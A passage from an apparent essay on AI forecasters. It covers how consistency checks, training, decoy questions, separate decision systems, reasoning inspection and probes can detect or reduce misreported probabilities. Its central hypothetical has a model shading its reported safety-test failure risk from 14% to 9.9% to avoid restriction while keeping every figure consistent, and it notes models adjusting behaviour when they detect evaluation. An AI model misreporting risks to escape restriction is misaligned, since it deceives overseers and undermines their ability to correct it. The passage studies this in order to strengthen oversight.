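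The first two add up to 78.33%, so the third is 3.34 points too high. Someone who could bet at these probabilities would buy bets on the two narrow ranges for 78.33 cents and sell a bet on the wide one for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever the stock did, leaving a profit of 3.34 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checks of this kind for tasks where people can't judge whether a model is right. For example, it found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse over time, which is impossible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten rules. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, in more than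 half of cases. An error counted as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen newer models and found that the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, although Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times as inconsistent.

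Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for a probability directly and also for the parts needed to calculate it. The direct and calculated probabilities differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some other models had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors.

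Developers can also train for consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its Dutch-book violations by 15%, though it got worse at making the probabilities of opposite events add up to 1. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a second model to reconcile GPT-5.1's answers to related questions. This reduced several measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten forecasts per question helped less, reducing inconsistency by 42% to 53% and improving the Brier score by 6.6%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or satisfy the other rules.

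None of this makes a forecaster honest. Suppose a developer will restrict its model if the reported risk of failing a safety test is 10% or higher. The model's own estimate is 14%, and the risk depends on whether the test contains trick questions.

| Event | Belief | Shaded report |
|---|---|---|
| The test has trick questions | 40% | 40% |
| The model fails, if it has them | 26% | 18% |
| The model fails, if it does not | 6% | 4.5% |
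| The model fails | 14% | 9.9% |
| The model passes | 86% | 90.1% |

Both columns are consistent. In the shaded column, 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 4.5% = 9.9%, and the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 100%. The model based every answer in that column on the same false picture. Andrews and Sarkar point out more generally that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is coherent. Paleka and colleagues add that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything.

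A consistency check can catch a model that misreports only the figure that matters. If the model reported 9.9% but answered the related questions honestly, those answers would imply 14%. This gap is 0.39 on the log-odds scale that Potash uses. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a gap of 0.39 would deserve a closer look. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average was 0.37, so the same gap would be an ordinary mistake. The check works best if the questions go to separate sessions and the model can't tell which one matters. As models become more consistent, careless lies become easier to spot, but models also get better at keeping their lies consistent.

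### Separating the forecaster from the decision

**Hiding the purpose.** A forecaster has less reason to distort its answer if it doesn't know how an organization will use it. Cao and colleagues found that stating the purpose of a score changed the score, and they recommend leaving the purpose out of prompts. They warn that a model may still infer it from earlier prompts or the framing of the task. The question itself can also reveal the purpose. If a hospital asks whether a generic drug works as well as the brand-name version, it is probably deciding which to use.

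Mixing real questions with decoys could reduce misreporting. Suppose only one in twenty questions about safety tests affects how the developer treats the model, and the model can't tell which. The expected benefit of avoiding restriction, 0.01 in the earlier example, falls to 0.0005, and the range of risks that the model would misreport shrinks from ten points to about two. But a forecaster often needs to know what the body will do, such as which treatment a patient will receive, and hiding a question's purpose can withhold that information.

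**Short horizons.** People have little time to react to a forecast that looks only days ahead, so the forecaster has less opportunity to steer events with it. But a forecaster with a stake in the decision can still gain by lying, as the weather forecaster can earn his kickback by lying about tomorrow's rain. Allowing only short-range forecasts also rules out many of the questions that matter most. The forecaster's goals can be short-term too. Armstrong and O'Rourke want an oracle to care only about its current answer, because a series of answers that are each harmless could be dangerous together. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce such a forecaster, but know of no way to guarantee it.

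A developer that scores forecasts against next week's market price or a rater's first impression rewards the forecaster for persuading the market or the rater. Waiting to score forecasts against the event removes that reward. But it also slows learning, and the forecaster can still benefit from a forecast that changes the event.

**Disclosing stakes.** A body that knows its forecaster gains from higher reports can correct the forecast or the payment. A developer could disclose what it sells, who pays it and what it rewarded in training. Disclosure is less useful for an AI system than for a person who takes a kickback, because the developer may not know what tendencies its training produced.

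**One system forecasts and another decides.** In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor only estimates probabilities. Separate software decides whether to release an answer, following explicit rules that people can audit. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of specified harms too much. The software, not the predictor, also chooses between fixed points, so in the bank-run example it could publish 10% under an openly stated rule. However, the software still relies on the predictor's estimates of harm. If the predictor shades them, the software's decisions will be based on false numbers, even if its rules are good.

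Separating forecasting from decision-making doesn't remove the forecaster's stake in the decision either. The weather forecaster has no vote on where the mayor holds her ceremony, so he has to lie to influence her choice. Federal Reserve Bank presidents without a vote may exaggerate their forecasts for the same reason, though the evidence is mixed.

### Inspecting reasoning and internal states

Overseers can inspect a model for evidence of what it believes, which outcomes can't provide. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote that the risk was about 14% but that a lower figure would avoid restriction, and then reported 9.9%, its written reasoning would be clear evidence of misreporting.

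Written reasoning contains useful information. When Yuan and colleagues withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from the model that reconciled its forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that the reasoning helps to explain the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the reasoning reveals every influence on them. In Gupta and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences that seemed to make its verdicts more lenient. The length of the reasoning is no guide either, since Potash found no general link between how much a model reasoned and how consistent its answers were.

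Developers could tie a forecast more closely to the reasoning given for it. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to list the statements an answer depends on, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the answer from them. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would then violate the laws of probability, and training would penalise it. The shaded column in the safety-test example would still pass this check. Bengio and colleagues accept that a model might hold beliefs it can't or doesn't put into words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model knows.

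Internal states are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read from them whether the model treats a statement as true. Paleka and colleagues cite work that looks for features related to truthfulness by applying consistency checks to these numbers. If a model reports a risk of 9.9%, a probe might show that it internally represents a higher one. But it is hard to tell whether the probe has picked up the model's own estimate, the figure it is about to report, or what it expects people to believe, because these usually coincide in the honest examples researchers would use to train the probe.

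A model may also behave differently under inspection. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Researchers could test an inspection method by training a model to understate certain risks by ten points, then checking whether inspectors who did not know this could recover the original figures. Success would show only that the method works on the kind of shading the researchers had trained.

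### Which motives each check addresses

| Check | Accuracy | Decision | Own treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only sealed forecasts | Yes, if sealed cases resemble the others | No; can make shading worse | No; can make shading worse |
| Keeping published forecasts out of training | Removes the reward for influence | No | No |
| Audits with fixed pay | Yes, if the auditor can estimate the true probability | Reduces shading | Reduces shading |
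| Consistency checks | Catch careless misreports, not steering | Catch careless shading | Catch careless shading |
| Hiding the purpose | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Short horizons | Partly | No | No |
| Late scoring | Only against persuading raters or traders | No | No |
| Disclosing stakes | No | If the stake is known | If the stake is known |
| Separate decision-maker | Can take over the choice between fixed points | Limits power, not the motive | No |
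| Inspecting reasoning or internal states | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
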